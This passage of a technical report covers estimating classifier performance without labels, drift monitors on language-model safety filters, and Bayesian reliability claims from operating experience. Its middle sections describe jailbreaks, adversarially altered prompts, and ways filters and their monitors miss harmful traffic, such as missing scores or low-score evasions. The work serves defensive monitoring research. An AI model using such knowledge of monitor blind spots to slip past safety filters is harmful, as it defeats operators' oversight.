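| TPOT | 2.2 points | 6.2 points |

These averages give equal weight to low and high ranges of the true error rate. POT's advantage is large, but it depends on the class shares staying the same, which Zang and colleagues assume. If 60 ships had arrived, the detector would have been right every time and POT would still have reported an error rate of 40%. If the detector had instead flagged 20 readings, all of them the wrong ones, the shares would have matched and POT would have reported an error rate of 1% when the true rate was 40%. All the recordings come from one radar over less than three days, so they can't show how well the assumption holds over a year.

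### Estimating recall

A railway needs to estimate recall more than accuracy. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that estimates recall, precision, F1 and AUC as well as accuracy. Classifiers trained mostly on harmless cases tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one, but most earlier methods correct the confidences for all classes in the same way. MOVAL corrects each class separately, so that its estimates match the true results for that class on labelled data. Across 6,572 test settings, mostly involving changes in how the images were acquired, it reduced estimation errors for real-world classification tasks by 43% compared with earlier methods.

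Calibrated probabilities make it possible to estimate a confusion matrix without labels. In the 10,000-case example, the 925 flagged images should have an average obstacle probability of 48.6%, which implies 450 hits. The 9,075 unflagged images should average 0.55%, which implies 50 misses, so the estimated recall is 90%.

This estimate of recall is fragile because it depends on very small probabilities. If the average probability for unflagged images were 1.05% instead of 0.55%, the estimated recall would fall to about 83%. If the detector assigned probabilities near zero to a new kind of obstacle, the estimated number of misses would barely rise, however many of those obstacles it missed.

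### Why no method can always work

Suppose the detector learned to ignore fallen branches because the railway's heavy locomotives could run over them safely. The railway then switches to lighter locomotives, which branches can derail. If 200 of every 10,000 images show a branch, there are now 700 obstacles instead of 500. The detector still finds 450, so its recall falls from 90% to 64%.

The images haven't changed, and neither have the detector's outputs. Any monitor without labels calculates its result from these, so its chance of raising an alarm is the same before and after the change. If the railway has set the monitor to raise a false alarm in at most 5% of normal weeks, the monitor will detect the fall in recall in at most 5% of weeks. A better algorithm or more images wouldn't help. The railway can learn of the change only from other information, such as its records of which trains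 it runs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes the same argument for any statistic calculated from the inputs alone.

Changes in the inputs can be ambiguous too. Suppose the detector begins to flag 1,350 of every 10,000 images instead of 925. This could be a label shift, where obstacles are more common but look the same as before. It could also be a covariate shift, where the kinds of images the detector flags are more common, but an image of any given kind is as likely as before to contain an obstacle.

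| Per 10,000 images | In the test | Now, if label shift | Now, if covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 925 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Hits | 450 | 900 | 657 |
| False alarms | 475 | 450 | 693 |
| Misses | 50 | 100 | 48 |

Without labels, the railway can observe only the first row, so it cannot tell whether missed obstacles have doubled or become slightly rarer. Garg and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can remain even with perfect knowledge of the distribution of live inputs. The live accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined only if the assumptions about the change leave a single possible relation between inputs and labels.

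A monitor can also miss a large change that is visible in the data. Many monitors reduce each case to a single number, and different data can produce the same distribution of that number. In *Conformal Blindness*, Szabadváry (2026) constructs a very large shift in the averages of two related quantities that does not change the distribution of one such monitor's scores at all.

### Which assumptions help which methods

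Each method works only if something about the relation between inputs and labels stays the same.

| What must stay the same | Methods that rely on it | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer for a given input | Reweighting the test cases by input | Lighter trains make branches dangerous |
| The appearance of each class | Reweighting the test cases by class | Snow covers the fallen trees |
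| The relation between confidence and correctness | Average confidence, ATC, suitability filter, MOVAL | Rough seas cause confident mistakes |
| The share of each class | POT and TPOT | A storm brings down more trees |
| The relation between distance and errors | SafeML, when it estimates accuracy | A new camera changes the colours harmlessly |

Reweighting by input reproduces the 21% miss rate calculated earlier for a winter in which half of the obstacles occur at night. If obstacles are equally common by day and by night, the share of night-time images has risen from 0.2 to 0.5. Each night-time case therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and each daytime case a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. With 40 of 100 night-time obstacles missed and 10 of 400 daytime ones, the estimated miss rate is

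(40 × 2.5 + 10 × 0.625) / (100 × 2.5 + 400 × 0.625) ≈ 21%

The railway needs only a clock for this estimate. But no weight can help with snow if the test set contains no snowy images.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied performance estimation under strong assumptions about where a change comes from. Knowledge from outside the data can sometimes justify such an assumption. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives causal knowledge as an example. If a hospital knows that the only thing it has changed since last month is a scanner, it has good reason to think the share of patients with cancer is the same.

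### Alarms about harmless changes

Monitors that compare inputs raise many alarms about changes that don't matter. The feature that changed may not influence the classifier's decisions, or the classifier may still work well under the new conditions. Aslansefat and colleagues acknowledge that robust classifiers limit the usefulness of their distance measures. Large samples lead to more of these alarms. With 10,000 live images, a KS distance of 0.014 in brightness is statistically significant at the 5% level, but such a small change would rarely affect a detector.

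Monitoring the classifier's confidence instead of its inputs avoids some of these alarms, because only changes that affect the outputs can affect the monitor. But it can miss harmful changes. Ackerman and colleagues trained a classifier on small photographs with one class left out, then mixed images of that class into the live data. The classifier got all of those images wrong because it had no label for them. In one experiment, the omitted class had to make up 7% of the images before the monitor detected the change in at least half of the simulations.

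Another approach is to compare several models that fit the training data about equally well. If they mostly agree on the new inputs, the change is probably harmless. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a monitor called D3M that uses disagreement between models, and proves that, under certain assumptions, the monitor reliably detects harmful changes and rarely raises alarms about harmless ones. But in experiments, its detection rate varied noticeably between runs. Models trained on the same data can also make the same mistakes, as Zang and colleagues point out. On the railway with lighter trains, every model trained on the old labels might wrongly agree that a branch is no obstacle.

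## How well do live monitors work on the filters that guard language models?

A safety classifier labels a language model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. A company that runs a chatbot may block whatever the classifier flags, send it to a less capable model or ask a person to review it. Nobody reviews most conversations, so true labels are scarce and operators depend heavily on monitors that don't need them.

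Some production filters have two stages. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes one in which a classifier that takes little compute screens all traffic, using the internal activations of Claude, the company's language model, and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that the company also uses small, fast classifiers to choose what a slower one assesses. This saves compute, but a harmful exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the whole filter catches about 90%.

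The inputs to these filters change quickly. Users bring new topics and new mixtures of languages, and people who want forbidden answers keep looking for new ways to ask. The correct classifications also change when a company revises its policy. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) notes that fine-tuned classifiers then need new training data and retraining. Some changes are hard to spot. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that coded abuse of one group can increase while the text as a whole hardly changes.

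*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested detectors of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. A detector trained only on the first month of data caught 98.0% of jailbreaks at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts. Weekly retraining raised this to 99.8%, even when the detector supplied its own labels. That would cut the misses per 1,000 jailbreaks from 20 to 2, but the 98.0% figure has a margin of error of two percentage points, so the benefit could be much smaller.

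A score on a fixed set of prompts also becomes less informative as models improve. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a study of 60 benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the best systems had become hard to tell apart. OpenAI added difficult conversations from production to its tests of GPT-5.6 because its older tests had become "relatively saturated". Those tests measure the language model without its filters, but prompt sets for filters can become outdated in the same way. However, because OpenAI chose the new conversations for their difficulty, error rates on them don't represent average traffic.

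### Four classifiers and five kinds of change

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor on four safety classifiers. The monitor keeps the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores and calculates the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between them and scores from earlier harmless traffic. It raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a threshold, which Leong set using 50 streams of harmless prompts.

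Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind. Leong used five kinds: paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish (a Singaporean variety of English), harmful passages inside long harmless texts, jailbreaks from public collections, and harmful prompts that a program had altered to mislead one of the classifiers. Four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window sizes and 20 random repetitions make 800 experimental cells.

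The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800. Leong counts 694 of them, or 86.8%, as detections. In the other 106, the monitor raised an alarm before the change, in a parallel run without any change, or both. The 86.8% therefore reflects false alarms and not missed changes. The mean delay was 39.7 inputs with the smaller window and 45.6 with the larger one. This table gives the average delay over both:

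| Kind of change | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long texts | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Public jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Altered to mislead | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

Llama Guard's monitor took more than twice as long as DeBERTa's on paraphrased prompts but less time on altered ones, so an operator can't assume that a delay measured on one classifier will hold for another.

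A delay of about 40 inputs is close to the shortest possible for this kind of monitor. In a window of 100 scores, each new prompt's score replaces an old one, so k new prompts can move the KS distance by at most k/100. Reaching 0.292, one threshold that Leong used for DeBERTa, therefore takes about 30 new prompts even if their scores are unlike any before, unless chance differences have already raised the distance. When both methods had the same reference data, a sequential betting score took 35.7 inputs on average to detect a change, while the KS monitor took 27.5.

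The same arithmetic shows why the monitor has trouble detecting partial changes. If only 10% of the traffic is new, the distance shifts by at most about 0.1, however long the change lasts. In Leong's simulation, the KS monitor with a window of 100 detected at least 80% of changes only when they affected 20% or more of the traffic. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a change in 4% of the traffic after about 930 inputs. But its false alarm rate is unclear. On a mixture of harmless traffic, the rate was near 100% in one run of the experiment and 6.6% in another, and Leong did not reconcile the two results.

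### What the alarms respond to

In these streams, almost all the prompts before the change were harmless, and almost all those after it were harmful. Even a perfect classifier would give the later prompts much higher scores, so the monitor would raise an alarm although accuracy had not fallen. Leong stresses that the study tests whether monitors detect a constructed change in scores, not whether they detect a fall in accuracy.

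Leong's software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, so 200 of the 300 long texts reached the classifiers without their harmful passages. The monitor still raised alarms after an average of 25 to 47 inputs, mostly in response to an unfamiliar kind of harmless text.

The reverse case, in which a classifier wrongly gives harmful prompts low scores, is more worrying for an operator because those scores resemble the scores of ordinary traffic. Leong streamed 22 prompts that had misled DeBERTa, and the monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. This is weak evidence because 22 prompts can't fill much of a window. Llama Guard gave most of the same prompts high scores, yet its monitor detected the change in only 14 of 40 runs. Comparing the two classifiers' scores on each prompt worked better, raising an alarm on 37 of 49 prompts that DeBERTa had scored as safe.

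The monitor also raised more false alarms on realistic traffic. Leong had set its thresholds using harmless prompts from a single collection. On a mixture that also included general chat, code and creative writing, the false alarm rate for DeBERTa's monitor rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. An operator would presumably have to repeat this whenever the mixture changed, for example if a new feature attracted more fiction writers. DeBERTa itself wrongly flagged 62% of the creative writing prompts, and Leong removed those flagged prompts before the test.

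### A correction that failed silently

Leong's system was designed to adapt to the new traffic after an alarm by using conformal prediction, which lets a classifier output a set of labels instead of just one label. The set was meant to include the true label 90% of the time. If it contained both labels or neither, the system abstained.

The rule for including a label comes from 300 old examples with known labels. To adapt the rule, the system reweights the old examples to match the new inputs, as in the earlier estimate for a winter with more night-time images. Each example x gets the weight

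w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

The system estimates this ratio by training a logistic regression on the classifier's internal representations of inputs, each 768 to 4,096 numbers long, to tell old inputs from new ones. It keeps every weight between 0.1 and 10.

With so many numbers and only a few hundred examples, the regression could separate old from new perfectly for three of the four classifiers. Every old example then appeared completely unlike the new traffic, so every weight dropped to 0.1. Equal weights leave the rule almost unchanged, and the system carried on without any error message. A common check on such weights is the effective sample size:

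ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

It was about 300, the highest possible value. This meant that the weights carried no information, although an engineer would usually take a high value as a good sign.

Compressing each representation to 32 numbers solved the problem for public jailbreaks. The share of cases whose set included the true label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 numbers, the correction failed again for ShieldGemma. Even the successful results are hard to interpret, because all the old examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful, which breaks the method's assumptions. Leong also did not measure how often the system abstained, which matters because a system that always output both labels would include the true one every time but be useless as a filter.

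### When the filter returns no score

Operators can also use a general language model as a filter by asking it to rate a message's risk from 0 to 1. Reasoning models work through a problem in hidden text before they answer, and operators may limit the number of tokens (short pieces of text) to save money. Leong tested three models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a limit of 16 tokens. None returned a valid score for any of 100 prompts, because the hidden reasoning used up all 16 tokens.

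In an earlier test, Leong's software recorded empty answers as 1.0, the highest risk, and Leong at first mistakenly attributed these scores to the models. With a limit of 500 tokens, the three models returned 299 valid scores out of 300 and separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly. If the software had recorded empty answers as 0, it would have let every harmful prompt through at the lower limit.

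Failures may be harder to notice at an intermediate token limit, because they then depend on the prompt. The o3 model needed 46 tokens to return a valid score for half of the simple harmless prompts, and 117 for half of the harmful ones. At 80 tokens, Leong's fitted curve implies valid scores for more than 99% of the harmless prompts, so a check on ordinary traffic would find almost nothing wrong. But o3 returned valid scores for only 13% of the harmful prompts at that limit. The experiment doesn't show that harmfulness caused the difference, because the harmful prompts also differed in length and contained unusual text.

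A filter can fail in a similar way when its inputs don't reach it. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), two text classifiers blocked none of 300 inputs, which ranged from plainly harmful to plainly harmless, because the relevant content never reached them. Operators can look for both faults by counting missing scores separately and by regularly sending known harmful and harmless cases through the live system. A KS monitor would probably detect a fault that made every score the same number, but it would not detect missing scores for a kind of prompt that makes up 0.1% of traffic.

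### Estimating whether each verdict is right

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, monitor something closer to accuracy, namely the estimated probability that each verdict agrees with the company's own policy. Their method works as follows:

1. The company writes a safety policy, and a person or a language model applies it to a sample of exchanges to produce true labels.
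2. For each exchange, the system records the classifier's verdict and its internal representation of the exchange.
3. A logistic regression learns to estimate the probability that a "safe" verdict is correct, and a second one does the same for "unsafe" verdicts.
4. In use, the system reverses any verdict whose estimated probability of being correct is below 0.5.
5. The monitor counts how often these probabilities fall below set levels. It raises an alarm if this keeps happening more often than in ordinary traffic.

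The method uses one regression to check "safe" verdicts for missed harmful content and another to check "unsafe" verdicts for harmless content that was blocked. Separate regressions gave better agreement with the policy than a single one in all 60 comparisons. For Llama Guard 3 on the WildGuardMix dataset, reversing doubtful verdicts raised agreement from 92.3% to 94.3%. The reversals caught 35% of the harmful exchanges the classifier had missed and reduced the share of harmless exchanges blocked from 4.1% to 2.6%.

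To simulate drift, Sandoval and Topcu left one category of harm, such as disinformation, out of the regressions' training data. Each test stream began with 2,000 ordinary exchanges. Over the next 19,000 exchanges, the share from the omitted category rose steadily from zero to 30%. They ran this test ten times for each of ten categories, and the monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs.

On this schedule, the median alarm came about 7,300 exchanges after the change began, when the omitted category made up 11.5% of the traffic. Roughly 420 exchanges from the category would have passed through by then. Leong's monitor needed only about 40 inputs, but in that study the traffic changed completely at once. Detection delays from different studies are therefore a poor guide to which monitor is better.

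A fairer comparison is with a plain KS monitor run on the classifier's scores in the same streams. It also detected all 100 changes, at a median share of 13.4%, or about 1,200 exchanges later than the new monitor. In 90 runs without drift, it raised no false alarms, while the new monitor raised 14. The correctness estimates gave somewhat earlier warning but many more false alarms, so they offer no clear advantage for detection alone.

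### What a repair achieved

After an alarm, the system gets 300 new labels and updates its two regressions. It then tests the update on 300 other labelled exchanges. It accepts the update if, compared with before the drift, recall is no more than 5 percentage points lower and the share of harmless exchanges blocked is no more than 5 points higher. If the update fails, the system can try three more times with further labels. If all four attempts fail, the company has to fine-tune the classifier.

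The system accepted an update in 79 of 100 episodes, usually after one attempt. Recall on the held-out test exchanges improved in 44 of the 79, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, with a median change of 1.4 points. In those last 35 episodes, the old regressions had at least as much recall as the accepted update, so they would have met the recall standard too. "Repaired" therefore often means only that performance was acceptable after the alarm.

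The test is also imprecise, since each recall figure has a standard error of 3 to 7 points. In one episode where every update failed, Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned the classifier and then tested several versions on 2,820 exchanges. The original classifier with updated regressions passed this larger test, so the fine-tuning prompted by the smaller test was probably unnecessary.

Repeated repairs can make the monitor less sensitive. After each repair, the system adds the new category to its reference traffic, which it treats as normal. In five series of successive changes, it accepted between zero and four repairs. Two of the series ended with a change that raised no alarm, because the reference traffic already contained so much harmful material. Without an alarm, the company collects no labels, so it can't tell whether the undetected change did any harm.

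All of this drift was artificial, and the monitoring tests covered only Llama Guard 3, on single exchanges in English. The method also needs access to the classifier's internal representations, which a company that rents its filter may not have. The labels treated as correct came from a single language model, GPT-5-Nano, which agreed with the dataset's human labels 93% of the time. When Sandoval and Topcu used the human labels instead, reversing doubtful verdicts lowered Llama Guard's agreement with those labels on WildGuardMix from 95.0% to 94.6%. Some of the apparent improvement therefore came from learning patterns specific to GPT-5-Nano's labels.

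### Evidence from filters in production

Developers' reports on their deployed filters mostly describe how often the filters interfere. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's earlier filter refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs, while the new one refuses 0.05% and adds about 1%. The lower refusal rate is a gain for users, but it doesn't show how many harmful exchanges got through, because a filter that had stopped working would refuse even fewer exchanges.

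Such low rates also make score monitors less useful. If refusals rose tenfold, from 0.05% to 0.5% of traffic, the extra high scores would move the KS distance by only 0.0045. Counting refusals would reveal this change at once. Neither method would reveal an increase in harmful exchanges with low scores.

OpenAI's reports are less specific about error rates. *Cyber Safety*, a guide for users of OpenAI's coding agent, describes classifiers that send high-risk traffic to a less capable model, and says OpenAI expects them to affect "a very small portion of traffic". *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the safeguards on a newer model may slow or stop legitimate work and that OpenAI will keep calibrating them, but it gives no error rates for the classifiers. *GPT-5.6*, the safety report on an earlier model, says that automated searches for weaknesses continue throughout deployment, and that staff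 reproduce, fix and retest any that people report. This can reveal problems that a fixed test would miss, but the cases come from a deliberate search, so they can't be used to estimate the miss rate on ordinary traffic.

*SIRF* (2026) reports that an online platform's model for assessing risky content ran for several months in two uses "with no degradation" of its gains in precision. The paper omits traffic volumes, exact thresholds and confidence intervals for compliance reasons, so readers can't tell how large a decline would have gone unnoticed.

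A random audit of the exchanges that the filter lets through could estimate its miss rate, but the audit must be very large when harms are rare. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and the filter catches 90% of the harmful ones. Only about one in 100,000 of the exchanges it lets through is then harmful, and reviewers would have to read about 300,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful exchange.

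## How much operating experience supports a safety claim?

A period of use without failures is evidence of safety because an unreliable system would probably have failed at least once. For example, the railway's 200 trains each run 5,000 hours a year and meet an obstacle about once every 1,000 hours, so together they meet about 1,000 obstacles a year. If they miss none in a year, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.3% per obstacle, with 95% confidence.

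How much operating experience is enough depends on the safety target. At one obstacle per 1,000 hours, the least strict safety integrity level (SIL 1) allows the system to miss 1% of obstacles, which the railway could demonstrate in about four months. SIL 3 allows it to miss 0.01%, and demonstrating that would take 30 years without a miss, while SIL 4 would take 300 years.

### Why testing alone can't show very low failure rates

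In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how long a program is likely to keep working after a period without failures. They used Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then updates it with the observations. If the failure rate is constant and the prior comes from a convenient family with two parameters, a and b, the probability of running for a further time t after t₀ hours without a failure is

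P(T > t) = [(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ

Setting a = 1 and b = 0 represents one kind of complete ignorance. With these values, a system that has run for t₀ hours without a failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without one. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of getting through another 1,000 is therefore only 50%.

Critical systems on civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This target is reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. But an assessor with no prior knowledge of a system would need to see a billion hours of operation (about 114,000 years) without a failure to give even odds of another billion without one.

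A strong prior belief can close this gap, but then the test adds very little. With a = 1, the median time to failure is b before the test and b + t₀ after it. An assessor who needs a median of a million hours and can test for only 1,000 must start with a prior median of 999,000 hours.

Littlewood and Strigini examined what might justify such a belief. A good development process and the use of several independently written programs both help less than one might expect. Even if a process has succeeded on all ten earlier products, an assessor with no other knowledge of the process should give the next one only an 11/12 chance of success. Independently written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining such evidence could raise demonstrable reliability only slightly. They pointed to a British nuclear guideline that rules out claiming a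 failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

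Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. If their true failure rate is λ_car and the human rate is λ_human, the distance that gives an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference with 95% confidence is

n = λ_car × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ_human − λ_car)]²

| Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to show the cars are no worse | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
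|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars would take about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

### Weighting errors by the operational profile

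A record without failures applies only to conditions like those in which the system ran. To make the conditions explicit, assessors can use the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a system meets in use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* presents a method for classifiers with four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells, each small enough that all its inputs should have the same true label.
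2. Use operational data to estimate Opᵢ, the probability that the next input falls in cell i.
3. Sample inputs from each cell to estimate λᵢ, the share that the classifier gets wrong.
4. Weight each cell's error rate by its probability and add the results: λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ.

Suppose a railway sorts images into two cells, clear and foggy. In testing, the detector misclassified 10 of 100,000 clear images and 5 of 500 foggy ones. The railway then opens a line through a foggy valley.

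| | Clear images | Foggy images | Total error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old line | 99% | 1% | 2.0 in 10,000 | 2.9 in 10,000 |
| New line | 95% | 5% | 6.0 in 10,000 | 9.6 in 10,000 |

The total has tripled, although the detector and its error rate in each cell are the same. The upper bound has risen even more, because the estimate now depends heavily on only 500 foggy images. Testing more foggy images would reduce this uncertainty much more than testing more clear ones. The calculation also treats the profile as known, but uncertainty about whether 1% or 5% of the images will be foggy would affect the answer as much as the classifier's errors do.

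Real images would require far more than two cells. Even the method's introductory example, which classifies points in a square, uses 62,500. For photographs, the researchers compress each image into a smaller set of features and examine only a sample of cells.

Many cells contain no labelled data. For these, the method decides the true label by a vote among the classifier's own outputs, assuming that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. If the detector missed 90% of the images in a cell of grey boulders, the vote would label the boulders as clear track, and the estimated error rate would be 10%. The method can therefore greatly underestimate errors on a kind of obstacle the detector has never learned to recognise. It also assumes that the collected data reflect real use, although developers often balance their training data between classes.

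### Assuming the worst prior

The choice of prior matters most when a system has had few or no failures, because the data do little to correct it. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out that assessors can rarely justify a complete prior distribution, but may be able to justify a single statement, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the least support to the safety claim.

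Suppose the claim is that the failure probability per demand is at most p. Before operation, the assessor has confidence θ that it is at most a stricter target ε. When there have been no failures, the worst prior puts probability θ on exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p. A good system is then as unreliable as a good system can be, and a bad one is as reliable as a bad one can be, so a clean record does little to tell them apart. After n demands without a failure, the confidence in the claim is

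θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the railway's assessor is 90% confident that the system misses at most 1 obstacle in 100,000, and wants 95% confidence that it misses at most 1 in 10,000. The assessor then needs about 8,300 obstacles without a miss, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. The fleet could gather this evidence in a little over eight years instead of 30.

The reduction depends on the 90% prior confidence. At 50%, the assessor would need about 32,700 obstacles, more than the rule of three requires. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the vehicle. If the subsystem doesn't use machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods.

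### What one failure does to the claim

A classifier can make two kinds of error, and Salako and Muhammad show that this makes a large difference after a failure. P is the probability that a decision is a false alarm and Q the probability that it is a miss, both out of all decisions. In their example, an assessor of a self-driving car's safety monitor starts with 90% confidence that P + Q is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ and needs 95% confidence that it is below a looser limit. These numbers are illustrative.

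As long as the monitor makes no errors, the assessor needs about seven billion correct decisions to support a limit of twice the target, whether or not the log records error types.

Suppose the monitor makes an error just after we reach 95% confidence in the safety claim. The table, calculated from Salako and Muhammad's formulas, shows how many more correct decisions are needed to restore that confidence. The calculation assumes that each kind of error has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵.

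| Correct decisions before the error | Further decisions needed if the log omits the type | Further decisions needed if the log gives the type |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 56 billion | 160 billion |
| 100 billion | 9 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| 900 billion | 9 billion | 14 trillion |

If 1,000 cars each made ten decisions a second, the two recovery times in the last row would be about 11 days and 44 years.

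The difference comes from how a sceptic can interpret the same record. If the log shows that the error was a miss, the sceptic can assume that a good monitor almost never misses anything but raises false alarms as often as the target allows. A good monitor would then be very unlikely to produce that miss. The long run of correct decisions would be only weak evidence that the monitor is good, because a good monitor would make errors nearly as often as a bad one.

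If the log records only "error", the sceptic has to work with a single total. A tiny total would make the error surprising, but the long run would then be what one would expect from a good monitor. A total close to the target would make the long run less favourable to a good monitor, but the error would no longer be surprising. The sceptic can't combine the two most damaging suppositions, so confidence recovers sooner. After 10 billion decisions, the tiny total is the more damaging one, so the middle column starts higher.

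Another of Salako and Muhammad's assessors loses all confidence after a single error and can never regain it. This assessor has stated a minimum for the total P + Q but no separate minimum for each type of error. Those beliefs allow for a good monitor that sometimes raises false alarms but never misses. The first recorded miss rules that monitor out, so under the worst prior only a bad monitor remains. Later successes can't restore confidence, because Bayesian updating never raises a probability from zero.

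An assessor can avoid this result by justifying a minimum probability for each type of error, even a tiny one. The exact value matters less than having a minimum, since raising both minimums a thousandfold, from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹², would only reduce the 14 trillion decisions to about 5.7 trillion. Salako and Muhammad suggest that the best results ever achieved by similar classifiers could support such a minimum. But benchmarks contain far too few cases to measure probabilities this small, so the assessor has to rely on judgement.

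An assessor who uses the worst prior with an incomplete log can therefore still be overconfident. The method guarantees the lowest confidence for the data as recorded, but a more detailed record of the same events could support even less. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible combination of error types and using the lowest. With two errors of unknown type, the assessor would consider two false alarms, two misses, and one of each. Operators can avoid having to assume the worst combination by recording the type of every error, although for a monitor that intervenes, this often requires the counterfactual labels described earlier.

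These calculations also assume that decisions are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extended conservative inference to dependent tests. Salako and Muhammad later relaxed the assumption for a monitor that had not failed. When the assessor had some doubt about independence, worst-case confidence at first rose with the number of correct decisions and then fell towards zero. A very long run of successes could come from a long stretch of easy conditions, in which even a bad monitor would succeed.

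### Evidence after a change

Salako and Muhammad limit their results to periods between significant software updates or changes of environment. After either, discarding the old evidence is hard to defend, and so is keeping all of it.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes keeping part of the earlier operating evidence when the context changes. In its example, an unchanged self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. For each season, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, partly because 9% of summer scenarios involve adverse conditions, compared with 14% in winter.

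The claim is that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, worst-case confidence is 84.4% with no winter evidence and about 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Those 1,000 winter scenarios raise confidence only about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence because it can't show whether summer is more dangerous than winter.

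The 90% figure is the weakest part of this example, because counting adverse scenarios compares only the dangers somebody has listed. Summer may bring others, such as more cyclists. The small credit for winter driving still shows how little old evidence counts when the assessor has real doubts about the new conditions.

Updates are harder to assess than new environments, because a small change to the software can have large effects. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, which could make the program less reliable by any amount. They saw no way to gain high confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards. If the railway updated its detector every month and discarded the old evidence each time, each version would meet only about 83 obstacles. If a version missed none of them, the railway could conclude only that its failure rate was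 below about 3.5%, compared with 0.3% after a full year without a miss on one version.

Zhao and colleagues extended conservative inference to updates by using partial beliefs about how the old and new failure rates relate. The assessor still has to justify those beliefs. For this purpose, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends comparing each version with the previous one and dating all evidence so that people can trace it to earlier versions.

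Operators can also limit the harm from a bad version by releasing it in stages. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes confidence bootstrapping, a method by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini in which each period of safe operation supports a somewhat larger next stage. The method relies on a worst-case prediction of future operation without failures, which Salako and Muhammad derive for a wide range of priors.

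Suppose a new version of the train's system has met 100 obstacles without a miss. The table gives the chance that it will complete the next stage without a miss. The last column assumes that the assessor was 90% confident beforehand that the version never misses an obstacle, and takes the worst case for the other 10%.

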